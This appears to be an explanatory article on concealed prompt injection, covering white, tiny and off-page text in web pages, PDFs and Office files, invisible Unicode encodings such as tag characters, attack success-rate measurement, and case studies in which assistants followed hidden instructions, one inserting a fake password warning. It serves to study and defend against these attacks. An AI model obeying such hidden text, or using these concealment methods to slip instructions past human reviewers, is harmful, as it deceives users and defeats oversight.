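# Concealed prompt injection: invisible text, tag characters and instructions hidden in images

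## What concealed prompt injection is

Concealed prompt injection is the practice of hiding instructions for an AI system in a document, web page or picture so that people viewing it do not notice them. A job applicant might add a sentence to a CV in white type on a white page, asking any software that processes the CV to recommend the candidate. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the program that scores applications also receives the extra sentence and may act on it.

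The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and refers to text that someone other than an application's operator or user puts into a language model's input, intending the model to follow it as an instruction. When the text arrives in outside content, such as an email, a web page or an uploaded file, security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection. Many writers also use "direct prompt injection" for cases where users type the text into a chatbot themselves and so have no need to hide it. The injected text is called the payload, and a payload concealed from people is a hidden prompt. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the security foundation's list of risks for language model applications, says that an injection need not be visible or readable to people as long as the model parses the content.

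### Instructions and data in one stream

The recruiting program shows why the attack is possible. Its developer has written an instruction to score whether each CV meets the requirements, and the software joins that instruction to the text of each applicant's CV. A component called the tokenizer splits the joined text into numbered units, or tokens, and the model computes which token is likely to come next. Labels can mark where the developer's words stop and the applicant's begin, but the labels are also tokens and can't force the model to treat the two differently.

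Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database engine never treats a supplied value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can mark outside text as data and train models to prioritise the developers' instructions. Both measures make a model less likely to obey an injection, but neither guarantees that it won't. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem, and advises developers to limit what a model can do after it has processed outside text.

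Early researchers of prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, where the attacker is someone else. They reasoned that once an application fetches web pages or opens mail, anyone who can write to those sources can get text to the model. They classified the possible harms using categories from computer security, including fraud, data theft and denial of service, and demonstrated examples on mock applications and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4.

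Concealment was part of that work from the start. Bing Chat's sidebar could read whatever page the user had open, and text on the page took effect even when the user could not see it. The researchers put their test prompts in HTML comments, which browsers do not display, and kept the files on their own machines so that no one else would run into them. They also had some success with an instruction inside an image, using a small vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text). Their demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on the systems of early 2023. They did not measure how often it worked because they judged that conversations vary too much for a simple count, but they noted that their prompts often worked on the first attempt.

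### One file, two paths

A person and a model receive the same document in different ways. The person reads the rendered view, which is the display a viewing program produces from the file. The model receives text that an extractor pulls from the file and a tokenizer splits into tokens. The person rarely gets to inspect the extracted text.

In a PDF, the letter a person sees can differ from the letter a model reads. A PDF page stores character codes. The font determines which shape the viewer draws for each code, while a separate table, ToUnicode, can determine which character a text extractor outputs. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, built a file in which one code draws an R on the page but the table maps it to an A. The model therefore receives an A where people see an R, although the file contains no hidden text. Storing the two mappings separately has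 legitimate uses in search and accessibility, and the PDF standard does not require their outputs to agree.

Liu and Ming constructed 25 discrepancies of this sort and tried them on seven commercial AI services, each of which let through between 12 and 21. The software that prepared the document mattered more than the model. The same model could receive different text from the same PDF depending on whether the file was uploaded through a web chat or a programming interface. The test files contained harmless false statements and no commands, so the counts show what can reach a model but not whether it would obey a hidden command.

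Office files have the same weakness. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined ten widely used extractors and found 19 kinds of location in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files where at least one extractor returns content that the normal display does not show. In another 12, visible content is missing from the extracted text. Common extractors also ignore number formats, so a spreadsheet cell that stores 1,000,000 but displays it in thousands as $1,000 is read as 1,000,000. A model misled in this way has received no instruction, so Li treats the case as misinformation, distinct from prompt injection. But an attacker can use any of the 19 kinds of location that expose unseen text to deliver an instruction.

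Instead of extracting text, some applications turn each page into an image and pass it to a vision-language model, so the model starts from roughly what the person sees. According to Li, text extraction costs about a hundredth as much, which helps explain why it dominates. Users can't be sure which method they are getting. In one web chat product that Liu and Ming tested, text from the extractor was absent for short PDFs but present for longer ones.

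Concealment works wherever the two paths yield different content, and the methods in use exploit three sorts of difference:

- **Styling.** The viewer draws the words in a form nobody can read, and the extractor discards the styling and keeps the words. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists matching text and background colours, tiny type, text underneath another object and text outside the visible page. Comments and metadata, which the normal display omits, have the same effect.
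- **Characters that are not displayed.** Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some, such as the tag characters, that normally leave no mark on the screen. They can still pass through extraction and reach the tokenizer.
- **Pixels.** A picture can contain writing too faint for a person to notice, or writing that becomes legible only after software has shrunk the picture for the model.

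Converting every page to an image should remove text that leaves no visible mark, whether the attacker used styling or characters that don't display, but it does nothing against a message in the pixels.

### Being missed, received and obeyed

A hidden prompt works only if the person misses it and the model both receives and follows it. Even a well-hidden prompt fails if the extractor skips that part of the file, and the model may not follow a prompt that arrives intact.

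*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives some idea of how rarely models can follow the injections they receive. The researchers took 100 distinct injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, each supplied in four forms. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% with the raw server response. The researchers explain that HTML preserves signs of hiding, such as styling and comment marks, while plain text presents the injection as one more sentence of the page.

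That explanation is plausible, but the experiment mixes in other effects. HTML and raw responses are long enough to exceed some models' input capacity, which left about a fifth of the HTML trials and a quarter of the raw ones without usable output. Excluding the failed HTML trials raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so a gap remains. Some injections also reach the model in only one of the four forms, because many site owners put them in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page and which only the raw response includes. In six trials, the model identified the injected instruction in its answer and still carried it out.

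Many defensive filters lose the same context because they inspect text only after extraction, which removes the words' position, colour and size. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) argue in *CrackedPDFs* that this discards the best evidence, since what makes a hidden prompt suspicious is often how the file delivers it, not what it says.

An injection can also work when its text is visible. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents, AI systems that can act through tools such as email, code and web browsers. The attackers put their text in message and review fields, code comments, sidebars and advertisements. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, in between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts. Some of the agents worked from screenshots, so in those scenarios the text had to be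 on the screen.

Hiding the text mainly helps an attacker get past human review. The attacker gains little from it when an agent browses with no one watching, but it helps when someone checks the file first. Li considers the risk greatest when the person who inspects a document is not the person who acts on the model's output, as when one employee approves a file and another relies on the summary. Someone who compared the file with the summary might notice the discrepancy.

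The competition also involved a different kind of concealment. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. This hides the effect of an injection rather than the injected prompt itself. An attacker may want to hide both, but hiding one successfully is no evidence that the other is hidden.

### Measuring how often it works

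The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model followed the injected instruction. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test for agents, pairs user tasks with attacker goals and measures the fraction of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The original suite has 629 pairs, but *SecOPD* (2026) reports results on a later version with 949, so two papers that cite AgentDojo may have run different tests.

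The choice of denominator can change the success rate fourfold on the same data. The competition recorded 8,648 successful attacks. Participants could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging, and they made 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions. The success rate is 3.2% per try, which is the figure Dziemian and colleagues use, or 12.8% per submission.

The number of tries an attacker gets matters just as much. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for a single attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.031)^15, or about 38%. The lower observed figure suggests that attacks succeed easily in some scenarios but often fail in others even after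 repeated attempts, a difference that a single average hides.

The setting can matter more than both. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Vague user requests also raise the rate. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on a Google model doing banking tasks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user's request left the action most open, and in 13.9% when the request fully specified it. A fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses in a defence. In the same paper, a filter cut the success of one standard attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but attacks generated to get around the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

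A success rate of zero therefore needs careful interpretation. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions, but in the transcripts the model often put off financial actions because it lacked details. The experimenters had to tell it that it had enough information to act before they could test its resistance properly. Small samples are another problem. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes across 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as independent trials, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the statistical rule of three.

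Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately. They note that nobody would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate beat the old treatment's three-year rate. Their examples concern jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model, but the reasoning also applies to prompt injection. Comparing one model's single-attempt attack success rate with another's 15-attempt rate fails the first condition.

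Comparisons within one test are safer. The Decoder reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This is reasonable evidence that Opus 5 better resists the attacks in that benchmark. It doesn't show how likely an instruction hidden in white text in a CV is to work, which depends first on whether the text extractor passes the instruction to the model.

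## Text hidden by colour, size and position

Web publishers hid text long before language models existed. Early search engines ranked a page partly by the words it contained, so some site owners filled blank areas with popular search terms in white type on a white background, which search engines indexed but visitors couldn't see. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, treats this trick as the direct precursor of hidden prompts.

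*Job seekers are using tricks like the ‘white font’ hack* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that job applicants were also hiding text in their résumés, pasting keywords from job adverts in tiny white letters for screening software to match. An executive at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup said the trick worked, but might explain only 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one.

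Hidden keywords can only improve a match, but once language models began to process the same pages, people could also use hidden text to make requests of the models. In March 2023 Mark Riedl, a computer science professor, added white text to his personal web page asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Bing soon described him that way. *PhantomLint* cites this as the earliest warning about hidden prompts in documents known to its author. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, used white text on his own page to ask Bing to include the word "cow" in its output, and the word appeared when GPT-4 wrote about him.

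Kai Greshake, lead author of the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, extended the idea from web pages to job applications by adding text to a PDF résumé so that an AI system would judge the candidate to be ideal. Hackaday's *Get that dream job with a bit of text injection* (2023) reported that the text also fooled AI summarisers. In the same year, a website called Bring Sydney Back had a 160-word prompt in its bottom left-hand corner, in tiny type the same colour as the background. The prompt told Bing Chat that it was now talking to a Microsoft developer and should take on the persona of "Sydney". It worked only if the user had turned on a setting that gave Bing Chat access to the open page.

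None of these demonstrations came with a success rate, but the odd requests helped show that the hidden text had worked. No other page called Riedl a time travel expert, so Bing must have got the claim from his hidden text. The cause was less clear when the journalist Kevin Roose later hid white text on his website telling AI models to portray him favourably. Chatbots began to praise him within days, but he had also received advice to place flattering information on other sites, and he admitted that he couldn't rule out coincidence. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, he therefore added a false claim about a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon, to serve as a tracer.

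Microsoft now treats hidden prompts much as search engines treat hidden keywords. Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* quotes a rule that lets Bing demote or delist a site that attempts prompt injection on its language models.

### How files separate words from appearance

An HTML file holds a page's text in elements such as headings and paragraphs. A separate language, CSS, sets the colour, size and position of each element, often from another file. A browser combines the two to draw the page. Saxton (2026) explains in *Hidden prompts in web content* that a simple text extractor keeps the text inside the elements but does not apply the CSS. White text therefore comes out the same as black text, and hidden text got through every extractor he tried.

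A PDF page is a list of drawing commands. One command chooses a font and size, another sets the colour, another moves to a position, and another draws a string of characters. An attacker can hide a sentence by changing its colour, size or position without changing the string. A text extractor still collects the string. It may use the positions to work out the order of the words, but it doesn't need the colour.

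Thienpreecha and Subramanian built their benchmark in this way, adding a block of such commands to every page of ordinary PDFs. Their 9,774 injected files combine off-page, near-margin and on-page placement with invisible, tiny, white or low-contrast text. They checked each file with several extractors and with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of letters into text. They kept a file only if raw extraction returned the payload and the page still looked clean. The benchmark therefore shows that attackers can combine these methods freely, but because of this selection it can't be used to estimate how often they work.

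Ordinary documents would be damaged if extractors discarded all invisible text. Scanned letters, for example, often contain an invisible layer of text that OCR software adds so that people can search and copy the words. Checking visibility is also laborious, because the extractor has to work out how the whole page looks. An image drawn later in the file may cover a sentence whose own drawing commands look normal.

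### The methods one by one

Two tests from 2026 show which kinds of hidden PDF text come through extraction. OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet* (2026) describes running a single PDF with an example of each method through 13 set-ups of ten extraction tools. Liu and Ming made a separate one-page file for each method and ran it through ten programs that both display PDFs and extract their text, including Adobe Acrobat. They compared the text each program extracted with the page as that program displayed it. A dash in the table marks a method without a comparable count.

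| Method | Set-ups that returned the text, of 13 | Programs that returned the text, of 10 | Legible in a screenshot or to OCR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matching the background | 12 | – | Not if the match is exact |
| Tiny type | 9 | 10 | Not at or near size zero |
| Transparent or unpainted text | 12 | 9 | No |
| Text cut off by a clipping mask | 11 | – | No |
| Text behind another object | 12 | – | No |
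| Text outside the page | – | 3 | No |
| Text in a switched-off layer | – | 6 | No |

The counts out of 13 come from one file and mostly default settings, so a different configuration could change them. Only one tool, LLMWhisperer in its form mode, kept out all five kinds of text that OneOffTech tested. OCR offers protection only when it replaces the text stored in the file. Two of the set-ups included an OCR engine and still returned white text, presumably because they also used the stored text.

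**Matching the text colour to the background** is the most common method, according to *PhantomLint*. Black text on a black web page is as invisible as white text on a white one. *Hidden prompts in HTML*, a blog post from a web-data company, claims that OCR can read text that blends into the background, but this is possible only when the colours differ slightly. If they match exactly, a screenshot contains no trace of the text. *PhantomLint* gives an example in which the OCR program Tesseract read text one step away from pure white on a white page, so a person can miss near-white text that OCR can still read.

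**Tiny type** has no exact size at which it becomes invisible. Text set at zero points takes up no space, while at half a point it looks like a speck or a thin line. At larger sizes, someone who looks closely can read it. Web pages can set tiny type with CSS, and Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* described the early attacks on Bing Chat as using a prompt in 0-point type. Tiny type is one of the easier methods to filter because the file gives the type size as a number. Four of OneOffTech's 13 set-ups left out the tiny text.

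**Transparent text** has its opacity set to zero. PDF also has a text mode that draws neither the inside nor the outline of each letter. Such text does not appear in a screenshot, but it stays in the file, and a person can still select it in a PDF viewer. A font that draws every character as a blank has a similar effect.

A **clipping mask** hides everything outside a chosen area, so an area of zero size hides the whole text. *PhantomLint* and OneOffTech both found that PyMuPDF, a text extractor, applies the mask and excludes the clipped text. Another common extractor, pdftotext, ignores the mask and keeps the text.

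**Off-page placement** on the web means positioning an element thousands of pixels to the left of the screen. The text remains in the page's HTML, so an extractor that ignores CSS keeps it. A PDF page has two boundaries. The MediaBox sets the full size of the page, and the smaller CropBox marks the area that viewers normally display. Text between the two is out of sight, but many extractors still return it. Even pdftotext omits text beyond the MediaBox, but ChatGPT could read it in a 2025 test reported in *PhantomLint*. Text that few standard tools extract may therefore still reach a commercial assistant.

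**Elements marked as not displayed** have normal uses in web design, such as menus that open on a click. One CSS setting removes an element from the layout, and another makes it invisible but leaves a gap. Simple extractors keep the words in both cases, and screenshots omit them. Microsoft Word has its own hidden-text setting. Li used it to put a false security certification into a compliance report, and two popular extractors, markitdown and python-docx, returned the claim as ordinary report text.

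**Text behind other objects** can be accidental, as when an image covers a paragraph in a badly laid out document. The covered words don't appear on the screen or in screenshots, but they remain in the file. An extractor can't distinguish an accident from an attack using only the text's drawing commands.

**PDF layers**, which the standard calls optional content groups, let an author switch parts of a page on and off. Extractors differ in whether they include text from layers that are off. *PhantomLint* reports that pdftotext omits this text, while ChatGPT received it. A screenshot shows the text only if the layer is on.

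**Comments, alt text and metadata** are the least dependable hiding places. Browsers don't normally show alt text, the written description of an image. Neither comments nor alt text count as page text, so many extractors drop both, as Saxton's test below confirms. They reach the model when a program passes it the raw HTML or deliberately collects descriptions. For instance, *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search web content before answering, extracts the title and description fields of SVG graphics. In PDFs, OneOffTech found that most tools ignored metadata and that tools do not open attached files unless asked.

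PDF also has an equivalent of alt text, called ActualText, that can replace visible words instead of adding to them. An author can attach it to any stretch of a page, so that the page displays "SAFE" while an extractor outputs "FRAUD". Liu and Ming found that five of their ten display programs returned the substitute text. None of the six text-extraction tools they tested separately did.

Almost none of these methods works after conversion to an image, but a service may not convert every file. In Google's Gemini 3 web chat, extracted text reappeared for longer PDFs. None of Liu and Ming's 25 constructions got through in files of 1, 40 or 80 pages. When they put the same page at the end of a 120-page file, 21 of the 25 got through, including all 11 that used hidden text.

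GPT-5.4 received text hidden by all 11 methods through OpenAI's programming interface. Off-page text, near-zero type and letters squashed to zero height no longer reached GPT-5.5, and they did not reach GPT-5.4 when Liu and Ming used it through Microsoft's Azure service. Text hidden by most of the other methods still arrived. The three blocked methods all use extreme sizes or positions, which software can detect without working out how the page looks.

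### Tests on email and document assistants

Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, described an attack on Gemini for Workspace, the assistant built into Gmail and Google's office programs. A researcher had submitted it to 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for reports of flaws in AI systems. The attacker sends an email with harmless visible text and an instruction in white or zero-size type. When the recipient asks for a summary, Gemini adds a warning that the Gmail password has been compromised and gives a phone number to call. The warning appears to come from Google, so the recipient has no reason to look for its source in the email. The email needs no link or attachment, so filters that look for those don't catch it.

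Figueroa attributed the success partly to a tag around the hidden text that made it look like an administrator's order. He did not report testing the same text without the tag, so this explanation remains a guess. He also did not say how many attempts he made, so the demonstration shows that Gemini could follow such text but not how reliably it did. Google had already published countermeasures after similar reports in 2024. According to TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025), the company said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack.

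A month later, the security researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT that used a shared document. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) describes a file that looked like a company policy on meetings but contained a 300-word prompt in white, size-one type. An attacker could share the file to the victim's Google Drive, or the victim might upload it without knowing about the prompt.

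### The council page

Saxton ran a more systematic test in September 2026 on the multi-agent system he uses at home. He published a fake council page that priced bin collections at £52 a year, and planted six instructions in it. Five were hidden, one each in an HTML comment, an element marked as not displayed, white text, an image's alt text, and a one-pixel element that screen readers skip. The sixth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants. Together, the instructions directed the system to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell him that the service was free.

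The instructions in the comment and the alt text never reached a model. The other four arrived as ordinary page text. One of those four was visible on the page, so three of the five concealed instructions reached a model.

Saxton then asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. He checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents.

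He doesn't rely on that result, because a differently worded page might succeed. Once any part of his system has read a web page, a program outside the model also blocks it from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of that run. The model attempted nothing that would trigger the block in this test. The test was also fairly easy for the model, because four unrelated demands on a page about bins look suspicious together, and a single plausible one might not. He tried only one page on one system, so the result is weak evidence about other assistants.

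### The algebra quiz

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) and his collaborators tested an instruction that looked much less suspicious. They made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical when displayed, each with five problems and an optional challenge. In the altered version, the PDF's extractable text also contained a sixth problem, to solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0. They also hid requests for the AI's provider and version and for a cryptographic signature, along with an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*, and reversed the stored order of two visible questions.

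They gave each PDF to Claude and Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. With the unaltered quiz, both assistants answered the five problems and the challenge. With the altered one, both also solved the sixth problem, correctly finding the roots 3 and 8. Neither assistant repeated the film phrase, complied with the signing request, or visibly answered the question about its identity.

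Claude noted that the extra problem was in the file's text but not on the printed page, and said it had included the problem for completeness. Codex said it treated notes directed at AI as content, not instructions, but it solved the problem anyway. Howard concludes that hidden text can add to a task even when the assistant rejects more obvious commands.

The printed quiz had five problems, so a teacher who checked it would not have expected a sixth answer, although the assistants arguably did what the user wanted. The user had asked for a complete answer sheet, and an extra algebra problem belonged on it if it was part of the quiz. Claude's remark also gave the user a chance to spot the discrepancy. The experiment can't provide a failure rate, because it consists of four answer sheets, one per assistant for each version, and Howard had no control over how either assistant processed the PDF.

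Saxton's page and Howard's quiz differ in format, software and wording, so comparing them can't show why the results differed. One plausible reason is that the sixth problem resembled the work the user had requested, while emailing configuration files was unrelated to bin collections.

Liu and Ming's larger experiment supports the idea that models readily accept hidden text that fits the document. When they asked the services to summarise the files, they counted a success only if the summary presented the planted false statement as part of the document, not if it warned about hidden text. Of the combinations of service and hiding method, 69 succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and 65 of those succeeded at least eight times. When they removed the hidden or altered text from their full set of summary and question-answering files, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content.

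## How invisible Unicode characters carry text

White, tiny or off-page text works only in formats that store colour, size or position. A plain text file stores none of these, but it can still contain hidden text because some Unicode characters are invisible in any font or colour.

### Characters that draw nothing

Programmers write a character's Unicode number, or code point, as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits, so H is U+0048 and i is U+0069. Files usually store code points as bytes in the UTF-8 encoding, which uses one byte for each character in ASCII (the older set of unaccented English letters, digits and punctuation) and two to four bytes for every other character.

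Some code points have no shape of their own and exist only to guide the software that lays out text. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode standard, describes many of them. The zero-width space, U+200B, marks places where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which don't put spaces between words. The zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, separates letters that would otherwise join, as Persian spelling sometimes requires. Variation selectors set the form of the character before them, such as the plain or emoji version of a symbol. Software that discarded all these characters would damage ordinary text.

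Researchers exploited invisible characters before anyone used them against chatbots. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) cites Boucher and Anderson's Trojan Source attacks, which used text-direction characters to hide vulnerabilities in source code. A programmer reviewing the code sees it in one order, while the compiler processes it in another. Boucher and colleagues also showed that invisible characters could make language software, such as machine translation systems, produce wrong results. Both kinds of attack interfered with how software processed visible text, whereas hidden prompts spell out a whole message in invisible characters.

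### From language tags to flags

The best-known invisible alphabet was designed to label the language of a text. Spellcheckers need such labels to choose a dictionary, and speech programs need them to pronounce words correctly. HTML could already carry the labels, but developers of simpler internet protocols found it too cumbersome to process. Whistler and Adams (1999), in *Language Tagging in Unicode Plain Text*, therefore proposed 97 characters to be used only for tags. These were copies of the 94 printable ASCII characters and the space, one character that opens a language tag, and one that cancels it.

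To mark a passage as Japanese, a program would write the opening character, U+E0001, and then the letters "ja" as U+E006A U+E0061. Other software could skip the tag with a simple test, because tag characters were never part of the text itself. Whistler and Adams wrote that the proposal raised no known security issues.

Martin Dürst, who worked on internet language standards, recalled in a mailing-list message, *For v3* (Dürst, 2014), that the Unicode Consortium added the tag characters to head off a rival scheme that put language information into byte sequences UTF-8 doesn't use. He said the consortium deliberately placed them in a remote part of Unicode, where each one takes four bytes, as a hint that it didn't really recommend them.

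Hardly anyone adopted the tags. The Unicode Consortium deprecated them in Unicode 5.1, and *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters* (Whistler, Adams and colleagues, 2010) formally retired the original proposal, calling it "an idea whose time never quite came". By then, HTTP-style headers and markup languages had replaced the tags as a way to identify a text's language.

Deprecating a character discourages its use but doesn't remove it from Unicode, so the tag block was still there when the consortium needed a way to encode regional flags. Unicode 8.0 and 9.0 lifted the deprecation from every tag character except U+E0001. Most national flag emoji combine two special letters, such as U and S for the United States. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales instead use a black flag followed by tag letters that spell gbeng, gbsct or gbwls, and then the cancel tag, U+E007F. AWS's *Defending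 LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* shows the sequence for England, which has one visible character and six invisible ones.

### Writing "Hi" in tag characters

The code point of each tag character follows from the ASCII character it copies:

tag code point = U+E0000 + ASCII value

The ASCII value of H is 48 in hexadecimal and that of i is 69, so "Hi" becomes U+E0048 U+E0069. Anyone can recover the text by subtracting E0000 from each code point. In UTF-8 the two tag characters take 8 bytes (F3 A0 81 88 and F3 A0 81 A9), while visible "Hi" takes 2. Whistler and Adams chose these values so that programmers could make out tags in debugging tools that didn't support displaying them.

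When software has no picture for a character, it normally draws an empty box or a similar symbol. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* makes an exception for whitespace and for default ignorable characters, which include tag characters and variation selectors. Software that doesn't support them should draw nothing. This rule lets an older phone that doesn't support the flag of England show a plain black flag without six boxes after it. But it applies to any run of tag characters, including one that spells a sentence and has no flag in front of it.

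Software also tends to preserve characters it doesn't recognize. Whistler and Adams said programs that don't interpret tags should leave them unchanged, just as they would leave text in a script they don't support. Otherwise, a program built for English might destroy a Tibetan sentence when copying it. Preserving unrecognized characters also lets hidden text survive copying, pasting and saving.

*Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives a harmless demonstration. The author wrote the words "Language Log" in tag characters between two square brackets in a text file. His browser displayed only the brackets, but a script that lists character codes found all 12 characters between them.

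On several Windows computers, the hidden words appeared as a string of accented letters and boxes because the browser detected the wrong encoding and treated each byte as a separate character. One reader found that Safari on a Mac hid the words but drew the left bracket slightly larger than the right one.

### Other invisible alphabets

Any two invisible characters can carry text if one stands for 0 and the other for 1. Graves used the zero-width space for 0 and the zero-width non-joiner for 1, and encoded each ASCII character as a sequence of eight. H is 01001000 in binary and i is 01101001, so "Hi" takes 16 invisible characters. Each of these takes three bytes in UTF-8, for a total of 48 bytes.

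The security researcher Johann Rehberger built a variant that he describes in *Sneaky Bits*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. It uses "invisible times" (U+2062) for 0 and "invisible plus" (U+2064) for 1. Both characters exist for mathematical notation, and users of his tool can swap in others. The method encodes the text's underlying bytes, so it can carry Chinese text or emoji, while tag characters can represent only printable ASCII. A Chinese character that normally takes three bytes becomes 24 invisible characters, which take 72 bytes. Rehberger concedes that this is wasteful, but it shows that two invisible characters are enough to hide any data, so blocking only the tag characters doesn't prevent hidden text.

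Variation selectors are more compact. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte. The byte value of H is 72, which corresponds to the 73rd selector because selectors are numbered from 1 rather than 0. "Hi" becomes U+E0138 U+E0159. Rehberger credits Paul Butler with the technique and reports that it doesn't seem to need an emoji or other visible character before the selectors.

| Encoding | Characters for "Hi" | Bytes in UTF-8 | What it can carry |
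|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 2 | 2 | Any text |
| Tag characters | 2 | 8 | Printable ASCII |
| Variation selectors | 2 | 8 | Any data |
| Zero-width binary | 16 | 48 | ASCII, in Graves's version |
| Sneaky Bits | 16 | 48 | Any data |

A variation selector normally changes how a character looks only in combinations listed by the Unicode Consortium, so unlisted combinations look like the character alone. In 2026 one of the consortium's technical committees decided to clarify the acceptable uses of variation selectors, because outside organisations were proposing specifications that used them to add invisible metadata to plain text.

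### Which characters are really invisible

The most detailed test of how these characters behave comes from a study of training data. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is meant to help authors find out whether someone trained a model on their work. The method marks documents with invisible characters before publication, so the researchers first needed to know which characters were suitable.

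The researchers took the 235 code points in Unicode's "control" and "format" categories and displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style CSV file. They rejected characters that drew a symbol or changed the layout, which left 130. They warn that some of these still show up as symbols or gaps in certain browsers and editors, and that characters that control text direction can change the display when the surrounding text runs the other way. They dropped nine more direction controls before building their marks.

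The figure of 130 excludes some invisible characters. The test didn't cover variation selectors because they belong to a different category, combining marks. Tag characters probably make up most of the 130, because the Unicode Consortium's *Language Tagging and Tag Characters* describes all tag characters as format characters.

Li and colleagues put the 130 characters into posts and files on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, and recovered all of them from each site by copying and pasting. Reddit and LinkedIn replaced many with escape codes in the page source, but they could still identify the original characters from those codes.

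PDFs preserved far fewer characters. When the researchers created a PDF with a common Python library and extracted the text, only 20 of the 130 characters came through while staying invisible on the page. With the Helvetica font, the PDF contained only two. Results also varied by viewer. Copying from Evince recovered 20 characters, from Acrobat Reader six, and from Firefox none. Another PDF generator might preserve more, but someone hiding a prompt in a PDF has easier options, such as white text.

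### From invisible characters to tokens

An invisible character that survives extraction still has to pass through the tokenizer. Many tokenizers work on bytes. Their vocabulary starts with the 256 possible byte values and adds longer units for common byte sequences, so a common word may be one token while a rare character becomes several. These tokenizers can represent every character, and they don't check whether a person could see it.

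Li and colleagues ran their 130 characters through ten tokenizers, including those of GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Only the tokenizer from Google's small T5 model ignored any of the characters, six in total. The GPT-4o tokenizer turned 64 of the characters into four tokens each and only 11 into a single token. Hidden text can therefore take up much more of a model's input than the same words written visibly.

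The researchers counted a character as recognised if it produced at least one token, which doesn't prove the model can tell which character it was. The T5 tokenizer produced exactly one token for each of the 124 characters it didn't ignore. Tokenizers of that kind often use a single catch-all token for everything outside their vocabulary. If that happened here, the model would have received 124 identical tokens. Byte-based tokenizers avoid this problem because the bytes identify the character.

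The main experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence that the characters stay distinct. The researchers trained two open models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B, on documents that contained repeated invisible marks. They prompted the models with the first part of a mark and checked whether the output contained the remaining 12 invisible characters in the exact order. A test based on these outputs detected 96.7% of the marked collections and produced no false positives. A model could not reproduce such a sequence if its tokenizer had merged or discarded the characters. The marks had no meaning in English, so the result shows that models can memorise invisible characters, but not that they can read words written in them.

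### How a model may recover the words

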